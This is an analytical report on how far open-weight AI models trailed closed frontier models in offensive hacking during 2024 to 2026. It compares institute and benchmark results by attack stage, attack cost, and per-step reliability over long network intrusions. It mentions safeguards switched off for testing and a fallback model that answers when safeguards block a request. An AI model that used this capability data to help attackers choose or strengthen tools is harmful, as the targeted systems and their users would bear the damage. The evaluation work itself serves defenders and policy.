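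### When fewer months mean a bigger gap

The same lag in months means a larger gap in skill when the frontier is moving faster. If skill is measured by time horizon, the closed model's horizon is 2^(lag ÷ doubling time) times as long as the open model's.

AISI measured lags of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released from January to September 2025, and 4 to 7 months for the two it measured from 2026. The table combines those lags with the doubling time AISI used in each period.

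| Lag | Doubling time | Closed model's tasks are longer by a factor of | Open-weight horizon if the closed horizon is 10 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 10 months | 8 months | 1.7 to 2.4 | 5.9 to 4.2 hours |
| 4 to 7 months | 4.7 months | 1.8 to 2.8 | 5.5 to 3.6 hours |

The lag in months fell by about a third, but the shortfall in task length grew slightly. The lag would have had to fall to between 3.5 and 5.9 months for the shortfall to stay the same.

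The calculation shows only that this is possible. It assumes steady exponential growth and applies the two doubling times to separate periods, but AISI's figure of 4.7 months covers the time since late 2024, which includes most of the period of the older lags. If horizons were already doubling every 4.7 months in 2025, the older lags meant a factor of 2.4 to 4.4, and the gap in skill has since shrunk. The April jump suggests a larger current gap, because the closed frontier was probably well above the trend line when GLM-5.2 was released. Whether the gap in skill narrowed therefore depends on a growth rate that AISI is unsure about.

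Epoch AI avoids the problem by reporting the lag in both months and points on its general index, which is not specific to hacking. In October 2025 it put the average lag at three months, or about seven points. For the period since January 2026 it reported four months and eight points, an increase of a third in months but only about a seventh in points.

### What widens the error

Dividing a score's margin of error by the frontier's monthly gain converts it from points to months. On AISI's 70 short tasks, a score near 50% has a margin of up to about 12 points either way. If closed models gain five points a month, that margin is more than two months. Some of the error cancels when the open and closed models attempt the same tasks, but repeating the attempts helps less than adding new tasks would. The expert level has only eight tasks, so each is worth 12.5 points. Epoch AI estimates that Mythos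 Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. That interval spans 10 months, which is longer than most estimates of the lag.

The choice of tests can affect the estimated lag far more than the margin of error does. CAISI's margin on V4-Pro's rating is 28 points either way, or about half a month. V4-Pro matched models about two months old on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, but it lagged by about eight months on CAISI's suite, which includes private tests and was finalized before CAISI saw the results.

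The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* reports a similar pattern more generally, with public benchmarks underestimating the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. It also notes that private tests can overstate the gap, because testers may use outside companies to host open-weight models, and poor hosting can make a model look worse than it is. CAISI guarded against this by running the weights of V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 on its own servers and checking that it could reproduce some of the developers' published scores.

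A closed model's name doesn't always identify which version an open-weight model has matched. Evaluators tested two versions of Mythos Preview, an early one from partway through development and the stronger one that Anthropic gave its partners in April. According to Epoch AI, the early version was close to GPT-5.5 on hacking tests. The later version finished "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts, twice as often as the early one.

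Dates add a final source of error. Take GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview, and suppose for the moment that they are equals:

- From Anthropic's announcement to GLM-5.3's launch is 4.2 months.
- From the announcement to the release of the weights is 4.7 months.
- If Anthropic's partners had the model four weeks before the announcement, the lag from their first use to the release of the weights is 5.6 months.

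Training dates would give another figure, but they are harder to determine. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by further training GLM-5.2. GLM-5.3's training therefore arguably began before GLM-5.2 came out. Training dates are useful for comparing how far apart the developers are technically, but not for estimating when attackers can use a model.

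## The lag as measured from 2023 to 2026

In the earliest comparisons, open-weight models did so badly that nobody could estimate their lag in months. The first such estimates are based on tests from 2025, and most of those published since put the lag at four to seven months.

### From zero out of 15 to a first range

In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), Fang, Bindu and colleagues gave several models 15 real n-day flaws, each with its public description. OpenAI's GPT-4 exploited 13 of them (87%). Every other model, including OpenAI's older GPT-3.5 and the open-weight models, exploited none. Without the descriptions, GPT-4 exploited only one flaw, so its lead was in developing exploits and hardly extended to finding vulnerabilities.

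The result gives only a minimum lag. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and the paper came out in April 2024, so open-weight models were at least a year behind if the original GPT-4 would have done as well as the version tested. The open-weight models may also have been better than their score, because a model that succeeds 18% of the time would still fail 15 tasks in a row about once in 20 tries.

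CAISI compared DeepSeek's models with American ones in *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models*, published in September 2025. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than DeepSeek's best. This gap can't be converted into a lag in months, because the comparison doesn't show which older American model DeepSeek had caught up with.

AISI's own tests found that open-weight models released from January to September 2025 trailed the frontier by 6 to 10 months. AISI published that range in July 2026, in a comparison with newer models, without naming the 2025 models or giving their scores.

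### AISI's study of July 2026

For its first public analysis, AISI tested two open-weight models, DeepSeek V4-Pro from April and GLM-5.2 from June, on short tasks and cyber ranges. It chose them because each was a candidate for the best open-weight hacking model at its release.

The 70 short tasks cover vulnerability research and exploitation, reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), attacks on websites, and cryptography. They come in four grades:

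- 18 tasks for a technical person with little security knowledge
- 25 for someone with one to three years' experience in security
- 19 for someone with three to ten years
- 8 for an expert with more than ten

GLM-5.2's four-month lag behind Claude Opus 4.6 was measured on these tasks. On the same tasks, V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which is five months older. Because 43 of the 70 tasks are in the two easier grades, an overall average could hide a large gap on the hard ones. That doesn't seem to be the case for GLM-5.2, which matched the February models in every grade.

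On "The Last Ones", the 32-step company network, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, where it stalled. It was about four months behind over the first third of the attack and fell further behind after that. V4-Pro did worse than even Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI saw broadly the same pattern on its other ranges.

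The headline figure of 4 to 7 months fits GLM-5.2, which lagged by four months on short tasks and almost seven on ranges. It does not quite fit V4-Pro, which lagged by more than seven months on the ranges. An estimate covering both models would be four to more than seven months. The Decoder's headline used only the four-month figure.

The two open-weight models were also cheaper to run. AISI compared costs at the prices that each developer advertised:

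| What AISI priced | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| One range run of 100 million tokens | About $85 (Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6) | About $46 (GLM-5.2) |
| One range run of 100 million tokens | About $85 (Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6) | $1.19 (DeepSeek V4-Pro) |
| One short task that both models always solved | $15.17 (Opus 4.6) | $6.12 (GLM-5.2) |
| One short task that both models always solved | $12.50 (Opus 4.5) | $0.28 (DeepSeek V4-Pro) |

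V4-Pro was about 45 times cheaper per short task than the closed model it matched, and GLM-5.2 about two and a half times cheaper. These ratios cover only tasks that both models solved on every attempt, which are probably the easier ones. The range prices are for a fixed amount of text, however far the model got, and V4-Pro got less far through the network for its $1.19. AISI used other companies to host the open-weight models, so its real costs may have differed from the advertised ones.

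AISI names two limits besides its small number of ranges. It made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so it probably underestimates them slightly, and the true lag may be a little shorter. The results also cover only hacking.

### CAISI on GLM-5.2

CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, published on 8 July, also matched the model to Opus 4.6 and so put the hacking lag at four months. The two institutes used different tasks, and CAISI hosted the model itself, in a compressed form that Z.ai appears to use for its own customers. These differences make it less likely that the institutes agree because of a shared mistake.

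Scores on CTF-Archive, CAISI's own collection of difficult capture-the-flag problems, show how far GLM-5.2 still was from the closed models on sale that summer.

| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |

A four-month lag can still mean a large gap in skill. Mythos Preview came out only two months after Opus 4.6 and scored almost three times as high as GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench.

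The four-month estimate might be slightly too low. Both tests in the table are public, and so are Cybench and CVE-Bench, the older tests that CAISI added to its rating. On CAISI's own private software-engineering test, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than Opus 4.6. If the same is true of hacking, a private test would show a longer lag. However, AISI also found a four-month lag using its own set of tasks.

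### GLM-5.3

Z.ai released its next model in August, and at least four organisations have since measured its hacking skill. Their results probably differ less than they appear to.

Fasano and colleagues note that CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September. According to The Straits Times, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency, described GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far and estimated that it trailed the leading American systems by around four months. Four months before GLM-5.3's launch was mid-April, and four months before the release of its weights was late April. Both dates are shortly after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

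Anthropic's own tests point to the same month. GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts and Mythos in 14%, The Straits Times reports. Anthropic would have needed about 2,200 attempts with each model for a two-point difference to be unlikely to be due to chance. If the two models are equally good at this, the lag is 4.7 months, measured to the release of GLM-5.3's weights. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in showing that its restrictions on Mythos were justified, so a government institute's matching result makes Anthropic's more credible.

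*中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026) covers an evaluation that Japan's AI Safety Institute, part of the government's Information-technology Promotion Agency, published on 30 October. The institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good at writing exploits as its predecessor, GLM-5.2. Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, two and a half times the 21.4% that CAISI gave GLM-5.2. CAISI used its own re-implementation of the test, so the two scores may not be directly comparable, but the Japanese result makes an increase of that size credible. Z.ai's score also puts GLM-5.3 above GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench and just below Mythos Preview. So on exploit development, at least, an open-weight model repeated April's jump within five months.

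Barry's figure of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 on Epoch AI's Cyber ECI seems to contradict all this, but the difference may come from the day he counted from. When Mantell and Stewart summarised the result in *The Epoch Brief* on 23 October, they wrote that today's best open-weight model scores about the same as the top closed models "from 6-7 months ago". Six to seven months before that day is 23 March to 23 April, a period that includes the announcement of Mythos Preview. On this reading, Epoch AI, CAISI and Anthropic all place GLM-5.3 at about the level of April's closed models, and Epoch AI's figure is larger because it is counted from almost two months after the weights were released.

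The other reading is to count back from GLM-5.3's release, which gives January or February. GLM-5.3 would then have matched roughly the same closed models as GLM-5.2 did in the two institutes' tests, which is hard to reconcile with a doubling of its exploit skill. This is possible, though, because an index built from about fifteen benchmarks may have rated GLM-5.2 lower than the institutes did. Barry's summary, that the model scores "where the closed-weight frontier stood 6–7 months earlier", fits either reading, but the first looks more likely.

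Only Irregular's network scenarios suggest a longer lag. GLM-5.3 completed three of the 13 scenarios. Help Net Security reports that its results followed a progression Irregular had already seen in closed models, beginning with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, more than eight months before Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights. Irregular did not claim that the two models are equal, so eight months is closer to an upper limit than an estimate. A longer lag on these scenarios would fit AISI's finding that open-weight models trail further on long attacks than on short tasks.

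### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro around 4 November. The developers' published scores suggest a hacking lag of roughly five months. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 74.7 on ExploitBench. Mythos Preview, from April, had scored 57.2, and Mythos 5, from June, was the first closed model to do at least as well, with 78.0. The estimate is provisional until an institute tests Kimi K3.1 Pro, because the three scores come from three different testers and Moonshot filtered hacking material out of the model's training.

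K3.1 Pro was closer to the frontier on general skill. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days that open-weight models took to reach earlier frontier scores. It puts K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. If the count runs back from 3 December, K3.1 Pro had matched a closed model from about 1 September, only nine weeks before its own weights were released. The filtering may explain part of the difference between nine weeks and five months. Much of the rest could come from the tests, because the two figures were measured by entirely different methods.

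### The estimates side by side

The table lists only the lag estimates for hacking. Where an evaluator named a matching closed model but didn't give the lag in months, the table uses the time between the two models' release dates.

| Published | Who measured | Open-weight model | Method | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Fang and colleagues | Several, 2023 to early 2024 | 15 disclosed flaws | At least 12, no match with GPT-4 |
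| September 2025 | CAISI | DeepSeek's best | Share of tasks solved | Not given |
| 2026 | Lyptus Research | GLM-5 | Time horizons | 5.7 |
| 4 June 2026 | Andrew Strait of AISI, in a remark | Open-weight models in general | Not stated | 5 to 7 |
| July 2026 | AISI | Releases of January to September 2025 | Internal tests | 6 to 10 |
| July 2026 | AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | 5 |
| July 2026 | AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cyber ranges | More than 7 |
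| July 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | 4 |
| July 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber ranges | Just under 7 |
| 8 July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Rating from several public tests | 4 |
| 17 September 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.3 | CAISI's assessment | About 4 |
| 29 September 2026 | Fasano and colleagues | GLM-5.3 | Working exploits, compared with Mythos | 4.7 |
| By 23 October 2026 | Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber ECI | 6 to 7 |

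Kimi K3 has no row because its joint British and American evaluation, which placed it above GLM-5.2, rests on preliminary tests.

### Why one model gets several lags

Each of the three open-weight models that evaluators have studied most closely has at least two lags, and the reasons differ.

For V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, the main reason is the length of the attack. AISI measured both models with the same methods in the same study, and both trailed by two to three months more on ranges than on short tasks. Part of that difference comes from release dates. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the two closed models that GLM-5.2 matched, came out more than two months apart, so a small change in score can shift the measured lag by that much. If GLM-5.2 had done slightly worse on the short tasks, AISI might have matched it with Opus 4.5 there too and reported a lag of seven months instead of four.

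Most of the spread in the lag for GLM-5.3 probably comes from the choice of end date. Counted from the announcement of Mythos Preview, the lag is 4.7 months to the release of GLM-5.3's weights and 6.5 months to the day of Epoch AI's newsletter. The shorter figure is the right one for how long open-weight developers took to catch up, while the longer one is more useful to an attacker who wants to know how old the available capability is.

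The measured lag also depends on the mix of tests, and evaluators disagree on whether open-weight models trail by more or less in hacking than in general. CAISI matched GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6 on hacking, a lag of four months, and with GPT-5.2, from December 2025, on all subjects together, a lag of six months. Epoch AI found the reverse, with an average lag of four months on the general index since January 2026 and a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 on hacking. Part of the difference could again come from the dates used to count the lag, and part from the private software-engineering test in CAISI's general rating, on which GLM-5.2 did poorly. A general lag is therefore a poor substitute for a hacking lag, since it could be either too long or too short.

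Hosting, token budgets and refusals seem to have affected the measured lag less. AISI and CAISI used different hosting and token budgets, and both still found GLM-5.2 comparable to the same closed model.

### Has the lag narrowed?

AISI reports a narrower gap in 2026 than in 2025, and the table seems to show the same trend. Ordered by the open-weight model's release date, the short-task and index figures fall from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025 to 5.7 for GLM-5, 5 for V4-Pro, 4 for GLM-5.2 and about 4 for GLM-5.3. These figures come from three organisations and at least three methods, though, so the evidence for a narrower gap rests mainly on AISI's own comparison of the two years.

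That comparison is hard to check because AISI's 2025 estimate of 6 to 10 months comes from internal tests and does not separate short tasks from ranges. If the estimate describes only short tasks, the lag on them has fallen by between one month (from 6 to 5) and six months (from 10 to 4). If it also covers ranges, the comparable 2026 figures run from four to more than seven months, which overlaps with the 2025 estimate. The lag on ranges alone shows no sign of narrowing, because the 2026 figures of just under seven and more than seven months fall within or next to the 2025 estimate.

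The choice of models could also make the lag appear to narrow. In 2026 AISI tested only candidates for the open-weight lead. If its 2025 set included weaker models, their longer lags would have raised the top of the 2025 range. The bottom of that range, six months, is probably the fairest comparison, since it presumably came from the best open-weight models of 2025. V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 were one and two months closer than that, respectively, on short tasks, but with 70 tasks the margin of error is about as large as these differences.

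AISI's 2025 figures end with models released in September and its 2026 figures begin with one released in April, so it has published nothing on the open-weight models released over the winter. Lyptus's figure of 5.7 months for GLM-5, which was released in that gap, lies between AISI's 2025 and 2026 figures. This supports a gradual decline in the lag, but Lyptus used a different method.

The lag has hardly changed since June, judging by CAISI, the only evaluator with two comparable results. It put GLM-5.2 four months behind the frontier and GLM-5.3 around four months behind. Keeping the lag constant over that summer was an achievement for open-weight developers, because the closed frontier had jumped in April and GLM-5.3 had to match that jump as well as the usual progress.

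The lag on short tasks therefore more likely than not narrowed between 2025 and mid-2026, probably by one to three months. There is no evidence that it narrowed on long attacks. The lag has clearly shrunk since 2024, when it was a year or more, though the 2024 figure depends on a single test of 15 flaws.

AISI could settle much of this by publishing the 2025 scores by model and type of task. Without those scores, other evaluators can settle part of it, because the open-weight models of 2025 are still available to anyone who kept a copy. A tester with a private set of tasks and old scores for closed models could run the open-weight models now and measure both years in the same way.

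## Measuring each stage of an attack separately

Barry's estimate that GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind is a single figure for all the stages of an attack. An open-weight model can match the best closed models at one stage and be half a year behind at another. Defenders prepare differently depending on which stage has caught up. If models find many new flaws, defenders need people to check and patch them, and if a model can move through a network without human help, they need better monitoring.

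Z.ai's model card for *GLM-5.3* has results from three hacking tests. CyberGym and ExploitBench scores are percentages, and ExploitGym scores are the number of working exploits out of 869 tasks.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | Opus 4.8 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 77.2 | 80.0 | 84.5 | 78.1 | 83.8 | 83.6 |
| ExploitBench | 24.4 | 32.2 | 54.4 | 40.0 | 78.0 | 76.5 |
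| ExploitGym, 2 hours per task | 29 | 36 | 105 | 80 | 181 | 216 |
| ExploitGym, 6 hours per task | 39 | 70 | 130 | 120 | 247 | 293 |

The six models are within about 7 points of each other on CyberGym and spread over 54 points on ExploitBench.

### Vulnerability discovery

At face value, GLM-5.3 matched Mythos 5 two months after Anthropic released it, or about two and a half months counting to the release of GLM-5.3's weights. However, Jessie (2026) notes in *GLM-5.3 Cybersecurity* that Z.ai's Chinese documentation gives 83.5% rather than 84.5%, which would put GLM-5.3 just below both closed models.

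It is also unclear which Anthropic model Z.ai used in its comparison. eWeek calls it Mythos 5, but the model card lists "Fable 5 (w/ fallback)". Fable is the version with more safeguards, and the fallback is probably another model that answers when those safeguards block a request. If so, 83.8% may understate what Mythos 5 can do.

The lag could also be longer than two and a half months because scores on the test are close to its ceiling. Z.ai's table leaves out Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If either model already scored about 84% in April, GLM-5.3 matched a closed model from April, and the lag is nearly five months.

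Other evidence on discovery is mixed. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported in June that two software companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, had separately found GLM-5.2 on par with leading American models at investigating attacks and finding vulnerabilities. That would make its discovery lag shorter than the four months CAISI measured for its overall hacking skill.

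Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes FrontierCyber, a harder set of problems on which Kimi K3 had no verified solutions. Kimi K3 made real progress, as GLM-5.2 had, but neither model's research led to a proven security impact. Memorization also inflates models' results on public code, as Irregular's review of GLM-5.3 showed. A fair estimate of the lag in finding vulnerabilities is therefore two and a half to five months, though the upper end is less certain than the lower.

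### Exploit development

GLM-5.3 trails Mythos 5 by 24 points on ExploitBench. The time gap can be estimated by finding the first closed model that scored higher than GLM-5.3. Z.ai's scores are two to three points higher than CAISI's for the two models that appear in both sets, GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8, so GLM-5.3's 54.4% corresponds to about 52% on CAISI's scale. The first closed model above that level was Mythos Preview, at 57.2%, which Anthropic announced 4.7 months before GLM-5.3's weights came out.

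Results on ExploitGym point to the same month. In its creators' spring tests, with two hours per task, Mythos Preview built exploits for 157 of 898 tasks, GPT-5.5 for 120 and GPT-5.4 for 54 (*ExploitGym*). GLM-5.3 did so for 105 of 869, just short of the two April models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The comparison is loose because Z.ai adjusted its time limits for each model's writing speed.

Exploit development has several stages of its own, and the gap widens with each one. Lee and Brumley tested three open-weight models in the spring: GLM 5.1, Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax M2.7. The table shows the number of flaws, out of 41, on which the best model in each group reached each tier.

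| Tier | Best open-weight model | Best closed model on general sale | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the faulty code | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Trigger the flaw | 16 | 27 | 37 |
| Gain limited control inside V8 | 3 | 16 | 35 |
| Break out of V8's protected area | 0 | 2 | 21 |
| Run the attacker's own code | 0 | 0 | 18 |

Open-weight models matched Mythos Preview at the lowest stage, where the task is mostly reading the published fix. They triggered fewer than half as many flaws as it did, and gained limited control on fewer than a tenth as many. An evaluation that stopped at the crash, as CyberGym does, would have found a much smaller gap than one that continued to code execution.

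ExploitGym ran its main test with the target's defences off, then added another stage by repeating the successful tasks with them on. Mythos Preview's successes fell from 157 to 45 and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21. The open-weight GLM-5.1 lost all four of its successes, but the closed Claude Opus 4.6 also lost all 15. The defences therefore separated the two April models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, from nearly all the others, open or closed.

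### Triage

None of the tests so far measures triage, meaning how accurately a model separates real bug reports from false ones. Graphistry's investigation benchmark comes closest, because investigating an attack also means deciding which signals matter, but it covers evidence of break-ins rather than bug reports.

ExploitGym suggests that closed models may sometimes give up on flaws they could exploit. Claude Opus 4.7 solved only 7 tasks, fewer than the older Opus 4.6, and spent an average of 14 minutes per task. It and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early after judging a flaw unexploitable. Some of the flaws were unexploitable, but Mythos Preview exploited 157 in the same collection, so some of those judgements were probably wrong. GLM-5.1 used almost the full two hours on an average task but succeeded only four times, which shows persistence but is little evidence of how well it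 judges flaws.

Human judgement is also an imperfect measure. Lee and Brumley describe cases in which Mythos Preview achieved much more with a flaw than experienced exploit researchers had expected the flaw to allow.

A count of discovered flaws doesn't measure triage without the number of reports that turned out to be false or trivial. This applies to Z.ai's claim, reported by Axios, that its GLM models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity. A cheap and useful test would be to give an open-weight and a closed model several hundred reports whose outcome the maintainers have settled, then compare the false alarms and missed flaws. The reports would need to have appeared after both models' training ended, because earlier ones are public and the models may have trained on them.

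### The joint British and American test of Kimi K3

AISI and CAISI published their evaluation of Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026, a week after Moonshot launched the model, and updated it on 12 August. Moonshot had not yet released the weights but did so later (TechInformed, *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*). Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, the institutes could run only a selection of tests, and they called the result preliminary. The evaluation matters because it measured exploit development and intrusion on the same model.

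| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Flaws on which the model ran its own code | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average steps on "The Last Ones", out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete runs of "The Last Ones" | Not given | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 for the best models |

The exact ExploitBench percentages come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The figures for leading models are averages, except for the complete runs. The institutes switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards, while Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the work.

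UK AISI and CAISI did not name the leading models. A commenter on Hacker News (2026) thought they were GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, but CAISI's July scores for those two average only 49%. Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol average 77% in Z.ai's table, so the institutes more likely compared Kimi K3 with the closed models of June. If so, the 44-point gap is to models only a few weeks older than Kimi K3, and it does not measure how far behind in time Kimi K3 is.

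Comparison with older models suggests that Kimi K3 lags the frontier by 3.7 to almost 6 months. On ExploitBench, it did better than GLM-5.2 and worse than both closed models from April. CAISI had rated GLM-5.2 level with February's Opus 4.6 in overall hacking ability, so the frontier probably passed Kimi K3's level between February and 7 April. The lag is counted from then to 27 July, when Moonshot had promised to release the weights.

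The range result suggests a similar lag, but with more uncertainty. Kimi K3's 17 steps fall between GLM-5.2's 11, which had matched Opus 4.5 from November, and the 22 that Mythos Preview averaged in April. Opus 4.6 got further than step 11, so it may be the nearest match, which would put the lag between five and six months. The lag could be as short as 3.7 months or as long as eight.

Kimi K3 can finish the attack, but it did so in only one of ten attempts, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. Mythos Preview finished three of ten in its first test, and that difference could easily be chance. Kimi K3 is more clearly behind the best models of the summer.

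Another test suggests a shorter intrusion lag. The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* describes an evaluation by the testing company Vals on two simulated company networks. In one, the model got in through a public website, and in the other it had to break into one company to reach a second. DeepSeek's open-weight model completed 73% of the tasks on average, against 81% for the model that OpenAI reserves for trusted partners. An attack with DeepSeek cost $2 to $3, and one with OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol cost $17 to $46. The eight-point gap could come from the choice of the two networks, and the share of tasks completed doesn't show how often a model finished the whole attack. Still, the result is evidence against a long lag on every network.

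Closed frontier models have since been tested on harder networks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) introduces a range with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted attack route. OpenAI's two Astra models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, from June, never did. A router misconfiguration gave the models an easier start than AISI had intended, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI gave no result for an open-weight model, so the lag at this level of intrusion is not yet known.

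### Why the later stages may lag more

Small errors add up over a long attack. Suppose a model completes each step with the same probability p and stops at its first failure. Its chance of finishing n steps is pⁿ, and the average number of steps it completes out of 32 is

p × (1 − p³²) ÷ (1 − p)

Working backwards from the averages on "The Last Ones" gives the success rate per step that each model would need.

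| Model | Average steps measured | Implied success per step | Chance of finishing 4 steps | Chance of finishing 32 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | 92.2% | 72% | 8% |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 95.8% | 84% | 25% |
| Leading American models | 28.5 | 99.3% | 97% | 80% |

In this calculation, Kimi K3 and the leading models differ by 3.5 percentage points on one step, 13 on four steps and 55 on all 32. Real attacks don't fit the calculation exactly, because models can retry and some steps are much harder than others. The measured rates of complete runs were lower than predicted, at 10% for Kimi K3 and 60 to 70% for the best models. The later steps might be harder, or the difference might be chance.

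Compounding explains large gaps in score, but it doesn't by itself lengthen a lag in months. If only success per step mattered, an open-weight model would match the same closed model on both short and long tasks. But AISI found GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 on short tasks and with Opus 4.5 on ranges.

One explanation is that short tasks are too coarse to show a small difference in success per step. A closed model that succeeds at 97.5% of steps and an open-weight model that succeeds at 96% would finish 90% and 85% of four-step tasks. A test with 70 tasks could easily miss that gap. On 32-step tasks, they would finish 44% and 27%. If so, the longer lag measured on ranges is also closer to the true lag on short tasks.

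The other explanation is that open-weight models lose reliability faster as an attack goes on, because they lose track of the plan or of what they have already found. GLM-5.2 lost track in this way in Irregular's scenarios, but Kimi K3, which is a month newer, kept better track of the attack and recovered from more of its mistakes. Open-weight developers may therefore already be fixing this weakness in planning.

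A shortage of example exploits in training data could hold back exploit development in particular. The Decoder suggests that Moonshot may have trained Kimi K3 largely on the outputs of Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so those outputs would include few finished exploits. That would explain why Kimi K3 did well on general tests and poorly on exploits, but this explanation depends on an American official's unproven accusation of distillation.

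GLM-5.3 shows that developers can make up for missing examples quickly. Z.ai attributes all of the model's gains over GLM-5.2 to further training, which Axios reports included practice on hacking tasks in controlled environments. The model's ExploitBench score more than doubled within two months, while its CyberGym score rose by about seven points. Exploit development may have lagged partly because open-weight developers had not yet worked on it much.

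### Could token limits explain the gap?

Critics of the institutes' tests offer a simpler explanation. The Hacker News commenter argues that Kimi K3 uses many tokens and probably reached AISI's limit of 100 million per run long before it ran out of approaches to try. The commenter also says that AISI counts text a model rereads from a cache, which makes the limit comparable to about 5 million tokens in other tests. AISI itself expects that its tests slightly underestimate open-weight models.

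The objection is weakest for exploit development. ExploitBench limits turns rather than tokens, so a model isn't penalized for writing at length, and Kimi K3 still failed to use any flaw to run its own code. In Lee and Brumley's tests, models got stuck at widely varying points in their 300 turns. If the turn limit had been the obstacle, most failures would have come near turn 300.

Prompting stuck models to continue helped open-weight models only a little. When Lee and Brumley's software did this, Kimi K2.6 gained limited control of V8 on three flaws instead of none, and GLM 5.1 stayed at three. GPT-5.5 rose from 13 to 22, so better prompting could widen the gap instead of narrowing it. CAISI used such prompts in its own ExploitBench runs.

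Extra time helped Kimi K3 on ExploitGym, raising its total from 36 exploits with two hours per task to 70 with six. But Mythos 5 went from 181 to 247 and GPT-5.6 Sol from 216 to 293, each gaining more exploits than Kimi K3. Even with six hours, Kimi K3 produced fewer exploits than Opus 4.8 did with two.

Time limits favor faster models, but speed doesn't explain the difference between the two open-weight models. Z.ai assumed that GLM-5.3 writes 115 tokens a second and Kimi K3 writes 40. At those speeds, GLM-5.3 can write about 830,000 tokens in two hours and Kimi K3 about 860,000 in six, ignoring the time spent running tools. With roughly equal amounts of text, GLM-5.3 built 105 exploits and Kimi K3 built 70.

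The objection is stronger for intrusion. AISI found that GLM-5.2 stalled at step 11, which suggests that it was stuck rather than short of tokens, but neither institute has published a comparable account of how Kimi K3's runs ended. The successful Kimi K3 run stayed within the token limit, as did the typical GPT-6.2 Astra run on the harder Zero Energy range, which used 73.1 million tokens according to Help Net Security. An efficient model can therefore complete an attack within the limit, but it is unclear what a less efficient model could do with more tokens.

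GLM 5.1 beat Opus 4.6 in a private test described in *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled*, which also supports the critics. The test used budgets of 5 million and 25 million tokens. The Hacker News commenter cites the same post as evidence about GLM-5.2, so the two sources are not independent. Token limits and weak prompting probably explain part of the measured intrusion lag, perhaps a month or two for Kimi K3, but little of the lag in exploit development.

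### A lag for each stage

The ranges below are judgements based on the evidence above, not statistical intervals. They cover the time from a closed model's announcement or release to the release of the open-weight model's weights.

| Stage | Main evidence | Lag in months | Largest doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability discovery | GLM-5.3 level with Mythos 5 on CyberGym | 2.5 to 5 | The test is near its ceiling, and models may remember public code |
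| Triage | No direct comparison | No estimate | Nobody has counted false reports side by side |
| Exploit development | GLM-5.3 just below Mythos Preview on ExploitBench; Kimi K3 between the closed models of February and April | 4 to 6 | Z.ai ran the GLM-5.3 tests itself |
| Intrusion | GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.5 on "The Last Ones"; Kimi K3 between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview | 5 to 8 | Few ranges, ten runs per model and a token limit |

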